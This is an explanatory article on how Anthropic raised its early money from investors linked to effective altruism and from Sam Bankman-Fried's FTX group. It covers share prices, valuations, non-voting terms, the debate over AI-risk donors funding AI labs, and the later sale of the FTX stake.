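# Anthropic's early funding from investors linked to effective altruism, and the FTX stake

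## Anthropic, effective altruism and FTX

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot Claude. Within about sixteen months of its founding, it raised $704 million from outside investors ($124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022). Much of that money came from people connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. About $500 million of it came from the businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The administrators who took over FTX sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 to help repay its customers. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the company ended that day with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

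### The company and its need for money

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had been its vice president of safety and policy. According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them at Anthropic. The founders left OpenAI in late 2020. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) attributes their departure partly to a worry that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety research.

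Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than profit. In Delaware, where many American businesses incorporate, the board of an ordinary company ultimately works to promote value for stockholders, according to the law firm WSGR's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

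In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk's bid was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that rejecting it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they believed Musk would be a bad owner. Gadinis said the board of a public benefit corporation could have taken that belief into account.

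The obligation is loose, though. A director meets it by making an informed, disinterested decision that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The public that the charter says the company should benefit cannot sue. How directors carry out the duty therefore depends a good deal on who owns the shares and who picks the directors, which is one reason the source of Anthropic's first money matters.

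Anthropic had around 40 staff when it announced the 2022 round, which came to about $14.5 million per employee. This was far more than it needed for salaries, and Anthropic wanted the money for computing. A developer trains a large language model, the kind of system behind Claude, by feeding it vast quantities of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the text well. Training uses large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the cost rises steeply as the model grows.

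Anthropic argued that safety research needed large, expensive models because some abilities and faults appear suddenly as models get bigger. In 2022, Dario Amodei spoke of studying "the unpredictable ways in which capabilities and safety issues can emerge at-scale". The argument is reasonable, but bigger models are also more powerful. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, Amodei described the goal as systems that were more capable and general as well as more reliable. Investors who feared advanced AI were therefore funding both safety research and the kind of system that made it necessary.

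### Effective altruism and the risk from AI

Effective altruism began as an idea among scholars at Oxford University. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, reports tens of thousands of followers in more than 70 countries. They start from the idea that good causes differ enormously in how much a given sum achieves. According to the estimate the introduction uses, insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life. On this reasoning, someone who cares equally about both lives should buy bednets.

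Effective altruists choose among problems by asking how large each one is, how much others neglect it, and whether extra work on it would do any good. Providing bednets easily meets these criteria. The same questions led part of the movement to a much stranger concern, that people might lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves.

Holden Karnofsky set out the case in 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation he had helped to found. (He is Daniela Amodei's husband, and he joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025.) He saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, by which he meant AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He expected the results to be mostly good, but thought catastrophe could follow if authoritarians or terrorists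 misused the technology, or if a highly capable system pursued a goal that its programmers had specified badly. Hardly anyone was paying for work on either danger. Apart from Elon Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI, Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

He mainly doubted whether anything useful could be done so early. The technology might be more than a century away, and research on it in 2016 might be wasted. He was persuaded by the shorter timeline he now took seriously and by conversations in which researchers described technical problems they could start on at once.

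Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was likely, but he argued that, in expected value, a small chance of an immense loss can outweigh a smaller good that is nearly certain. Many effective altruists give such a loss even more weight because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, since a catastrophe would harm every later generation as well as this one. Anyone who distrusts expected-value calculations based on guessed probabilities will find the argument weak. Karnofsky called much of his own reasoning "highly debatable" and warned that it would be easy to do harm in this field while trying to do good.

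The people who made this case and Anthropic's founders read, and in some cases wrote, the same papers. Anthropic's first funding announcement lists *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, among the team's earlier work. Karnofsky added a reference to it in his essay, and the movement's introduction cites it as an example of progress on the problem.

The movement's idea for finding donors to fund such work was "earning to give". *Earning to give*, by 80,000 Hours, defines this as taking a better-paid job than one otherwise would, in work one believes to be harmless or useful, and giving away much of the extra income, typically 20 to 50% of salary. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation within the movement, and the idea is among the things it is best known for. Its example is a Google engineer on $250,000 who donates half, enough to pay almost two charity directors at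 $65,000 each. One objection is that a lucrative career may do more harm than the donations do good. 80,000 Hours accepts the point and tells readers not to take harmful jobs for the sake of giving. It is also wary of people who set out to become extremely rich, because people with large fortunes are tempted to behave badly to keep them.

"Effective altruist" is a loose label for an investor. Some investors identify with the movement, either using its name for themselves or saying that its ideas guide their careers, as Bankman-Fried did. Others fund its causes, whatever they call themselves. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. They also co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Other investors have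 no known tie to the movement and may have bought Anthropic shares for the same reasons people buy shares in any promising start-up.

Effective altruism has no membership roll, and its own introduction describes anyone who tries to apply its principles as taking part, however little they give. A record of grants is therefore better evidence of a connection than being called an effective altruist. Buying shares also differs from donating to a research charity, because a donor gets nothing back, while a shareholder owns part of the company and can later sell that stake and keep the proceeds or give them away.

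### FTX and Alameda Research

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, where customers deposit ordinary money or digital currencies such as Bitcoin and trade one for another. An exchange earns fees, and the deposits still belong to the customers. Alameda Research, which Bankman-Fried also owned, was a trading firm that traded for its own profit. The two businesses should have kept their money separate, but Alameda spent money that FTX's customers had deposited. Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic through Alameda.

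Little of this was visible from outside in 2021 and 2022. Bankman-Fried had started his career at the trading firm Jane Street and had founded FTX with the stated aim of earning to give. 80,000 Hours featured him on its page about earning to give. He funded several projects meant to reduce the danger from advanced AI, as Mathews and Goldman note, and he gave money to politicians in Washington. When Anthropic announced its second round, SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) introduced the lead investor simply as the founder and chief executive of a cryptocurrency exchange. He would have seemed close to an ideal backer to anyone seeking money for AI safety research, because he was very rich and already persuaded that the problem was serious.

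In November 2022, large numbers of FTX's customers tried to withdraw their deposits at once. An exchange that still holds its customers' money can survive such a run by returning it, but FTX could not. The run exposed a gap of about $8 billion in customer accounts (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. 80,000 Hours has since written that it felt "betrayed and shaken" by the news and ashamed of having promoted him.

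### How a start-up sells shares

A young company that needs more money than it earns can raise it by creating new shares and selling them to investors. It usually does this in rounds, each at a single negotiated price per share. The first large round is commonly called Series A and the next Series B. The money goes to the company, and the founders keep their existing shares.

The founders of a hypothetical company hold 8 million shares. An investor buys 2 million new shares at $10 each, so the company receives $20 million. At that price, the 10 million shares now in existence come to $100 million. This is the post-money valuation, the value the round implies for the whole company, including the new cash. The investor holds 2 million of the 10 million shares, or 20%. Dividing the $20 million investment by the $100 million valuation gives the same figure, which is useful when a company publishes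 the amount it raised but not the number of shares.

A valuation of this kind is inferred from one sale. One investor has paid $20 million for a fifth of the company, and applying the same price to everyone else's shares gives a valuation of $100 million.

Suppose the company does well, and a year later it sells 2.5 million new shares to another investor at $40 each, raising $100 million. There are now 12.5 million shares, and the post-money valuation is $500 million. The first investor still has 2 million shares, but their stake has fallen from 20% to 16%, which is called dilution. They haven't lost money, because the shares they bought for $20 million are now worth $80 million at the new price. Dilution compounds with each round. In the second round the company sold a fifth of its enlarged total of shares, so every earlier holder kept four fifths of their former percentage. If it sells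 a tenth in a third round, the first investor's stake will fall to nine tenths of 16%, or 14.4%. An early investor who buys no more shares can end up with a small percentage of the company and still be very happy with the investment if the company has become very large.

Investors in these rounds usually buy preferred stock, which has rights that the founders' ordinary shares lack. The most common is the right to be paid first if the company is sold or wound up. If a buyer had bought the invented company for only $30 million soon after the first round, an investor with ordinary shares would have received 20% of that, or $6 million. With preferred stock on the usual terms, the investor would have recovered the full $20 million, leaving $10 million for the founders. This protection matters much less when a company succeeds, and holders then generally convert their preferred stock into ordinary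 shares.

Shares normally carry a vote on who sits on the board, but a company can also sell non-voting shares, which give their owner a claim on the company's value but no say in how it is run. If the first investor had bought non-voting shares, that investor would have owned a fifth of the company's value and had no votes.

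## The 2021 Series A and its investors

Anthropic registered in California on 3 February 2021, according to AI Business. On 28 May, it announced a $124 million Series A led by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found the internet-calling service Skype. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms, and the others then join on those terms. The other investors included James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt. Anthropic did not name the rest or publish how much any investor had put in, so the fraction that came from people connected to effective altruism cannot be determined from the announcement.

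### What the money was for

Anthropic said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems. It wanted these systems to be steerable (people can direct what they do), interpretable (people can work out why they do it) and robust (they keep working properly in unfamiliar conditions). It planned to build prototypes, make more use of human feedback in developing and deploying its models, and hire researchers, engineers and operations staff. Anthropic did not mention a product in the announcement, and Amodei expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". The investors were therefore buying shares in a company that had nothing to sell and had not announced when it would.

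Anthropic's 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) quotes, committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Investors had limited means of checking whether it did so. AI Business pointed out at the time that a Delaware public benefit corporation has to report to its stockholders on its public benefit every other year, but nobody has to audit or certify the report.

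### The price and the terms

Anthropic did not announce a valuation. Websites that collect funding data list an unconfirmed figure of $550 million. At that valuation, $124 million would have bought about 22.5% of the company.

Forge's *Anthropic stock* gives an estimate with clearer origins. Forge runs a marketplace for shares in private companies and estimates valuations from the charters those companies file. It lists 48,574,420 Series A shares at $2.57 each, for a total of $124.62 million, and puts the post-money valuation at $623.11 million. On those numbers, the investors bought 20% of a company with about 243 million shares. Forge does not guarantee its data, and a charter gives the number of shares a company may issue, which can include unissued shares. If about 28 million of the 243 million were unissued, the same share price would produce the $550 million figure, but there is no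 evidence that anyone calculated it this way.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who turned down an invitation to invest, remembers a third figure, a valuation of $1 billion, which would put the stake at 12.4%. He was recalling it years later, while Forge's figure starts from share counts in a legal document, so a fifth of the company is the best available estimate.

The shares were preferred stock with votes and the usual right to be paid first in a sale. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the charter as it stood in 2024, quotes a clause on amending the arrangements for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose members of its board. One of the two ways to amend the arrangements requires the support of half the Series A shares, counted separately from the rest of the preferred stock. This gave the first investors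 a say that later, much larger investors did not automatically get.

The right to be paid first turned out not to matter, because in May 2026 new investors paid $589.01 a share, about 229 times the Series A price. By then, new share issues had reduced the Series A shares from about 20% of the total to about 3%, but that 3% was worth roughly $28.6 billion at the new price.

### The named investors

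**Jaan Tallinn** made his first fortune from Skype and was worried about AI long before 2021. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from powerful technology, in 2014. He was also an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google later bought. Dario Amodei approached him, among others, in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026). Tallinn gives away much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he has said that about half of his giving does not appear in the fund's list. Whether or not he calls himself an effective altruist, he funds the work on AI risk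 that effective altruists also fund. He invested in Anthropic again in 2022, as did McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

**Dustin Moskovitz**, the Facebook co-founder, is the largest donor to effective altruism among the named investors. In 2017 Open Philanthropy used his money to donate $30 million to OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders later left, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then purely a non-profit. In 2021 Moskovitz bought Anthropic shares, which he later moved to a foundation.

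The Center for Emerging Risk Research, later renamed Polaris Ventures, is the only organisation among the investors Anthropic named. Despite its new name, it is a grant-making foundation, not a venture capital firm. In 2021 it committed $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with people and each other. Like Tallinn and Moskovitz, it funds causes that the effective altruism movement supports.

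**Eric Schmidt**, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, has no known tie to effective altruism. In 2021 he was chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government. That March, the commission warned that America could lose its lead in AI to China and urged the government to spend much more. Someone with that view could welcome a new American AI laboratory whether or not it made AI safer.

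**James McClave** is the investor whose connection to effective altruism is least clear. AI Business identifies him only by his company, Infotech, a statistical consulting and software business in Florida. He trained as a statistician and co-wrote widely used statistics textbooks. Little is public about why he invested or whether he has given to effective altruist causes.

Forge lists about a dozen more participants, including the start-up programme Y Combinator and several venture firms. The list is not very reliable, because it includes McClave twice, as James and as Jim, and Anthropic's announcement mentions none of the firms. Three of the five investors Anthropic named had funded work on AI risk of the kind effective altruists support, and one of them led the round.

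### Why a venture capital firm did not lead the round

Tallinn and Moskovitz invested their own money, so they could wait longer for a return than the venture capital firms that lead most rounds of this size. Those firms invest other people's money and usually have to return it, with a profit, within about ten years, so they want a company to grow quickly and then be sold or go public.

This probably mattered to the founders. They had left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting products first. By 2021, OpenAI had taken $1 billion from Microsoft, trained its models on a Microsoft supercomputer and licensed its technology exclusively to the company. AI Business called OpenAI "something of a Microsoft vassal". Amodei said in the funding announcement that he was "thrilled to be working with investors that support us in this mission". Chief executives say similar things about most investors,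 but the statement fits the choice he had made.

Tallinn's own explanation is similar. As he understood it, the founders could easily have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps at a higher valuation, but didn't want the profit motive of venture capital to play a large part in their early strategy. Tallinn has an interest in believing this, since it implies that his money was replaceable and his influence benign. Even so, his account is plausible, because several of the founders had worked on GPT-3, then the best-known large language model.

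Dai suspected that Anthropic had another motive for inviting a number of people from effective altruism and the overlapping "rationalist" community, which discusses reasoning and AI risk online. He thought it wanted their implicit endorsement. He also considered the kinder possibility that Anthropic wanted safety-minded shareholders who could hold it to account, but the terms he remembers being offered did not fit that. People like him would have invested through a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one investment on behalf of several people. The vehicle's manager, who had no reputation for worrying about AI risk, would have cast all the votes. Anthropic said that start-ups commonly do this. Dai accepted that, but pointed out that some vehicles let each investor direct their own share of the votes.

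The two explanations are compatible, since a company can want patient money and also value how its investors' names look to potential recruits. But Dai's account weakens the idea that Anthropic chose these investors to supervise it, at least for the smaller ones.

### Should people who fear AI pay for it?

Tallinn believes that advanced AI could end human civilisation, but he invested in a company that set out to build more capable AI. Critics find this hard to defend because they think a new laboratory adds to the competition, which pushes every laboratory to move faster and leaves less time to make the technology safe. Some of them regard Anthropic's founding as a mistake that worried donors could have prevented by refusing to fund it.

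Tallinn answered this criticism in an online exchange in 2025. He said critics usually assume, wrongly, that AI would not have happened without his investment, or not nearly so fast. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories he can imagine, venture capital funds Anthropic from the start. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He said he does this because he gives more when he is richer, and because the world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best.

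He nevertheless called the criticism fair from the standpoint of functional decision theory. Most people judge a choice by what that one choice will cause. Under functional decision theory, a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Suppose ten investors who fear what a company is building can each supply a tenth of its first round. Each reasons that refusing would achieve nothing because the other nine, or someone like them, would cover any gap. All ten therefore invest, and their shared reasoning funds the entire round, although no single investor made the difference.

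Tallinn had Dai in mind when he made this concession, because Dai had recently described turning Anthropic down. Dai helped develop this family of decision theories, but he declined to use it here because he doubts that it applies to humans. People differ in their attitudes to risk and money, their moral intuitions and their trust in others, so the group whose decisions mirror one's own may be tiny. If Tallinn had refused to invest, Moskovitz might still have invested. Dai relies instead on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

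The concession also weakens Tallinn's argument less than it first appears to. In the example, the round fails only if all ten investors refuse and nobody else steps in. Venture capitalists don't share the ten investors' fears, so a rule for worried people would not apply to them. If Tallinn is right that venture firms would have provided the money, Anthropic would have existed even if every effective altruist had refused to invest. The dispute is therefore mostly about what venture firms would have done in 2021, a question of fact that decision theory can't settle.

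The evidence on this is mixed. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI shows that large sums were available for this kind of research, and the founders' work on GPT-3 would have impressed investors. But Anthropic's next round doesn't support Tallinn's case, since FTX supplied most of the money. Venture firms invested large sums in Anthropic in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT had shown how popular such systems could be. In early 2021 they might have agreed to invest, but perhaps less, or after a delay, or on condition that Anthropic built a product sooner. A delay would support the critics, while early pressure to build a product would support Tallinn, because Anthropic might then have started as a more commercial company.

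Dai's main reasons for declining to invest hold even if Anthropic could have raised all of the same money elsewhere. He did not want to signal that starting another AI laboratory was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were careful enough. A young researcher would not have taken a venture firm's investment as a sign that people who worry about AI trusted the company. Dai also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about Anthropic. He did not discuss his refusal in public until 2023 because he had formed his view of Amodei's thinking from a private document Amodei had written, "The Big Blob of Compute".

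How much that signal helped Anthropic is uncertain. Some critics argue that much of its early talent joined because safety-minded people seemed to endorse the company, and that this talent accounts for much of the company's value. Tallinn agrees that the names of "aligned" investors may have helped with early recruiting. The dates suggest that those names did little to attract the first group of staff. Most of those who came from OpenAI had left it by January 2021, months before the round became public, and they knew Amodei personally. The investors' names could have had a much larger effect on people who joined later.

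Tallinn hesitated over the signalling problem and discussed the investment with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the most pessimistic researchers on AI risk. He now does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, although he allows that the difference may not be visible yet.

The financial half of Tallinn's argument has worked out better than he could reasonably have expected. An investment of $10 million in the Series A would have been worth about $2.3 billion at the May 2026 price, enough to fund more than fifty years of Survival and Flourishing Fund grants at their 2024 level. But shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Tallinn has admitted that this limits his giving and that his policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. Anthropic did not list until November 2026, and early shareholders usually have to wait some months after a listing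 before they can sell, so the money may come too late to pay for the research that would have helped most.

If Anthropic does extremely well, other donors who hold its shares will also become rich and look for good AI safety projects to support. The best projects will find money quickly, and each further dollar will do less. This weakens Tallinn's argument that AI shares pay out exactly when the money is most needed. His reasoning still holds if the need grows faster than the supply of donations, but nobody has shown that it does. Dai does not regret missing the profit. He finds it hard to identify people or projects that he can trust not to do more harm than good, and he has often regretted his past attempts to fund others, so the chance to become very rich in order to give the money away is not worth much to someone with those doubts.

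Critics also worry that investors may keep quiet. An investor who criticises the company can lose a place in later rounds, and supporting strict regulation can reduce the value of the shares. Dai could avoid this problem by not investing. Tallinn invested but has not kept quiet. He signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In December 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told the BBC that AI training should pause. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) used his words "That process needs to stop" as a headline. A pause would stop work that his investment at $2.57 a share helped to start, and would almost certainly lower the value of his shares.

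## The 2022 Series B and the FTX investment

On 29 April 2022, eleven months after its Series A, Anthropic announced that it had raised another $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led the round, and Anthropic also named Caroline Ellison, Jim McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as investors. As in 2021, it did not publish a valuation or how much each investor had paid. Most public information about Bankman-Fried's investment came out later, when FTX was bankrupt and its administrators had to disclose its assets to a court.

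### Where the $580 million came from

Ellison and Singh both worked for Bankman-Fried, Ellison as co-chief executive of Alameda Research and Singh as FTX's director of engineering, so three of the six named investors came from the same group of businesses. The other three had also invested in 2021, but Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt were not on the new list. The list also included no venture capital firms or large technology companies.

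In *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried*, a letter to the trial judge, US Department of Justice prosecutors put Bankman-Fried's investment at about $500 million. That was 86% of the round, leaving about $80 million from other investors. It is unclear whether the $500 million included any purchases by Ellison and Singh. If they paid separately, the FTX group's share was higher.

Bankman-Fried's businesses supplied about 71% of the $704 million Anthropic raised across both rounds. Most of Anthropic's early funding therefore came through an effective altruist, even before counting Tallinn, Moskovitz or the Center for Emerging Risk Research. However, the money Bankman-Fried invested belonged to FTX's customers.

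### The date and the owner of the shares

Accounts of when Bankman-Fried invested differ by about six months. The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* and *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) ("The most regrettable investment in history"), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, both date the investment to October 2021. Grigera Naón, drawing on an interview that Bankman-Fried gave the *New York Times* in November 2026, gives late 2021. But the prosecutors' letter dates the investment to 2022, and Semafor's *FTX’s big AI bet could help bail out customers*, from June 2023, dates it to spring 2022.

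Neither date is obviously wrong. The prosecutors had the companies' financial records, but they were asking the judge to exclude evidence of the investment's later value, and that request did not depend on the month Bankman-Fried invested. Semafor may have used the date of Anthropic's announcement. The Block was reporting on a court motion by FTX's administrators, who also had the records. Bankman-Fried may have agreed to invest in October 2021 and completed the deal in 2022, since a large round can take months to close and a lead investor usually commits before the others. That would fit all of these accounts, but it is a guess.

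The difference matters for judging the investment. In October 2021 Anthropic was eight months old and had closed its Series A only five months earlier. By April 2022 it had published a series of research results. Cryptocurrency prices were also high in late 2021 and fell heavily during 2022, so a few months' delay could have left Anthropic negotiating with a much poorer backer.

It took longer to establish who owned the shares. Anthropic had named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor, not one of his companies. Around the time of FTX's collapse, a participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?*, guessed that Bankman-Fried held the shares personally and had mixed his own funds with FTX's. If so, the administrators would have had to show that they could claim his personal assets before selling the shares.

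According to Huxiu, he had in fact invested through Alameda. Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* quotes a court document that refers to Anthropic shares "held by the Debtors", meaning the bankrupt companies, which included both FTX and Alameda. The quotation therefore does not show which company owned the shares. Which one it was made little practical difference to FTX's customers, because the administrators controlled all of the companies and were selling the shares for the whole group.

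### What FTX paid

Huxiu, citing court papers, gives the holding as 44,539,240 Series B preferred shares. If Bankman-Fried paid $500 million for them, the price was about $11.23 a share. The $500 million is approximate, but an error of $5 million would change the share price by only 11 cents.

The Series A investors had paid $2.57 a share less than a year before. Bankman-Fried paid about 4.4 times as much for shares in a company that still had no product. He got 44.5 million shares for $500 million, slightly fewer than the 48.6 million that the Series A investors got for $124 million. At the 2021 price, $500 million would have bought nearly 195 million shares, or more than 40% of the company.

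He got a much smaller stake. Huxiu and *The Making of Dario Amodei*, a Big Technology profile based on interviews with Anthropic's leaders, both put it at 13.56%. Dividing $500 million by 13.56% gives a post-money valuation of about $3.7 billion, though people often quote $4 billion. At the time of the collapse, a participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion took the $4 billion figure from a news article and calculated that all the Series B investors together held about 14%.

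Forge's estimate that Anthropic had about 243 million shares after the Series A allows a rough check. At $11.23 each, the whole $580 million would have bought about 52 million new shares, for a total of 295 million. The table compares this with the other two figures at the same share price.

| Starting point | Total shares | FTX's stake | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge's 2021 share count plus the new shares | 295 million | 15.1% | $3.3 billion |
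| The reported stake of 13.56% | 328 million | 13.56% | $3.7 billion |
| The often-quoted valuation | 356 million | 12.5% | $4.0 billion |

The three results differ only in the number of shares they count. Start-ups set shares aside for their staff, and Anthropic was hiring, so it may well have created another 34 million shares for employees between the two rounds. That would make the first row match the second. The $4 billion figure could be $3.7 billion rounded up. The second row is the best estimate, because it uses the most precise reported figure and the other two are easy to reconcile with it. FTX's percentage fell to 7.84% by early 2024 as Anthropic issued more shares.

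Bankman-Fried's price looks high compared with what investors paid a year later, after the success of ChatGPT had sent them looking for AI companies. Semafor reported that by June 2023 Anthropic was worth $4.6 billion and had raised $750 million in several months. If the $4.6 billion includes all of that new money, the existing shares were worth about $3.85 billion, only 4% more than after the Series B. Even if it includes none of the new money, their value had risen by no more than about 25%.

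That was very good for Anthropic's founders and earlier shareholders. They gave up less than a sixth of the company for $580 million, and each Series A share more than quadrupled in value on paper. A more demanding investor could have asked for twice the stake for the same money and still paid more per share than Tallinn had.

### How Bankman-Fried and Amodei came together

Bankman-Fried and Dario Amodei moved in the same technology circles, and both were worried about powerful AI. Mutual acquaintances put them in touch shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, according to the *New York Times* reporting that Grigera Naón summarises. Amodei left in December 2020, so they probably met several months before the Series A closed. Anthropic did not name Bankman-Fried among the investors in that round.

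Bankman-Fried's money had a fairly clear appeal for Anthropic, which planned to train large models and had less funding than its main competitors. Huxiu points out that OpenAI had Microsoft's investment and DeepMind belonged to Google, while Anthropic had no large cloud-computing company supporting it. A deal like OpenAI's with Microsoft would have brought in money and chips, but it would also have given a large technology company an interest in what Anthropic released and when. Bankman-Fried had no cloud business or AI products to promote.

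Bankman-Fried's motives are harder to separate. Amodei told Big Technology that Bankman-Fried was optimistic about AI as an investment and interested in safety. Someone who said he was earning to give would have had reason to invest on both counts. If Anthropic's research made AI safer, the investment would have done some good before he donated any of the profit.

He was also spending freely, making numerous other bets with customers' money, as Grigera Naón notes. An investor who quickly places large sums of other people's money may not bargain hard over the price, which could explain the high valuation without any special enthusiasm for Anthropic. But few of his investments were as large, and he had known about the company almost from its beginning, so he is unlikely to have bought the shares without much thought.

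### Non-voting shares and no seat on the board

Bankman-Fried led the round and supplied 86% of it but did not get a board seat, which an investor in that position would normally expect. According to Amodei, his shares also carried no votes.

FTX's lack of voting rights had a limited effect on control of Anthropic. If every share had carried one vote, FTX would have had 13.56% of the votes and the Series A investors about 15%. Even together, they could not have outvoted the founders and staff, who held most of the remaining shares. Making FTX's shares non-voting slightly increased the other shareholders' voting power. If all the other shares carried votes, the Series A investors' portion would have risen from about 15% to 17%.

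A board seat would have given Bankman-Fried more information and influence. Directors can see a company's accounts and plans, and they vote on matters such as appointing the chief executive and issuing new shares. The other directors can outvote a single director, but they still have to hear the objection and answer it. Without a seat, he had to rely on what Anthropic chose to tell him or was obliged to tell him under its investment agreement.

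Bankman-Fried kept the financial rights of preferred stock, which usually include being paid first in a sale. The law can also guarantee holders of non-voting shares a vote on a few matters. In Delaware, for instance, they can generally vote on a change to the company's charter that would damage the rights of their class. These rights would have protected the value of FTX's investment, but would not have let him influence which models Anthropic trained or how quickly it released them.

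Little of this was public at the time. When Anthropic announced the round, it described Bankman-Fried as the lead investor and did not mention votes or board seats. Daniela Amodei spoke of making sure the company had the "culture and governance" to develop AI responsibly as it grew, but she did not connect this to the new investors. Seven months later, as FTX was failing, people who followed the company closely still did not know the terms. One participant in *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?* asked whether whoever acquired FTX's shares would get a board seat. Under the terms Amodei later described, FTX did not have a board seat to transfer.

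### Amodei's "red flags"

Amodei explained these terms in a 2025 Big Technology profile. He said Bankman-Fried was a good fit in some ways, but he recalled enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. "Red flags" is the interviewer's paraphrase. The profile quotes Amodei directly as saying that Bankman-Fried's later behaviour was "much, much, much more extreme and bad than I ever imagined".

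By then, FTX had been bankrupt for more than two and a half years and Bankman-Fried was in prison, so almost anyone who had done business with him had a motive to remember having doubts. Amodei also had a practical reason to emphasise his doubts, because they make Anthropic look careful in how it took a fraudster's money. He does not say what the red flags were, so his recollection is hard to test.

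Amodei's description of the terms deserves more trust than his description of the motive. FTX's administrators and the investors who bought the shares in 2024 had the share documents, so they could have contradicted him if Bankman-Fried had held votes or a board seat. People outside Anthropic cannot as easily check what Amodei thought about Bankman-Fried in 2021.

Anthropic might also have withheld the votes without distrusting him, as it has with investors it had no reason to suspect. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". The founders had left one company after disagreeing with its leaders and could have decided to limit the power of any very large investor in their new one. Wei Dai's recollection of the Series A also fits this explanation, since the smaller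 investors he described would have had no direct control over their votes.

However, the Series A shares did carry votes, and Tallinn had led that round. If Anthropic had simply wanted to keep control, it could have withheld votes from him too. The terms fit Amodei's account, but they do not prove it. Anthropic may have changed them between 2021 and 2022 because Amodei was warier of Bankman-Fried than of Tallinn, or because Bankman-Fried alone was putting in $500 million, whereas the Series A investors had put in $124 million between them.

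If Amodei did see warning signs, keeping Bankman-Fried out of the company's decisions was a sensible precaution, and it worked, because no FTX representative sat on Anthropic's board when the exchange collapsed. But it only addressed the risk that Bankman-Fried would be a bad influence. It didn't protect against the risk that he was investing money he had no right to use. To investigate that, Amodei would have had to ask where a trading firm had found $500 million, and he does not claim to have asked.

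In Amodei's defence, investors with far better access to FTX also missed the fraud. Sequoia Capital and SoftBank, two of the world's best-known technology investors, both bought shares in the exchange, which reached a peak valuation of $32 billion. They were risking their clients' money, so they had strong reason to examine FTX's accounts. Amodei was selling shares to Bankman-Fried, and start-ups do not usually investigate an investor's finances in depth when they raise money. It is a little unfair to expect a company of about 40 people to have discovered the fraud.

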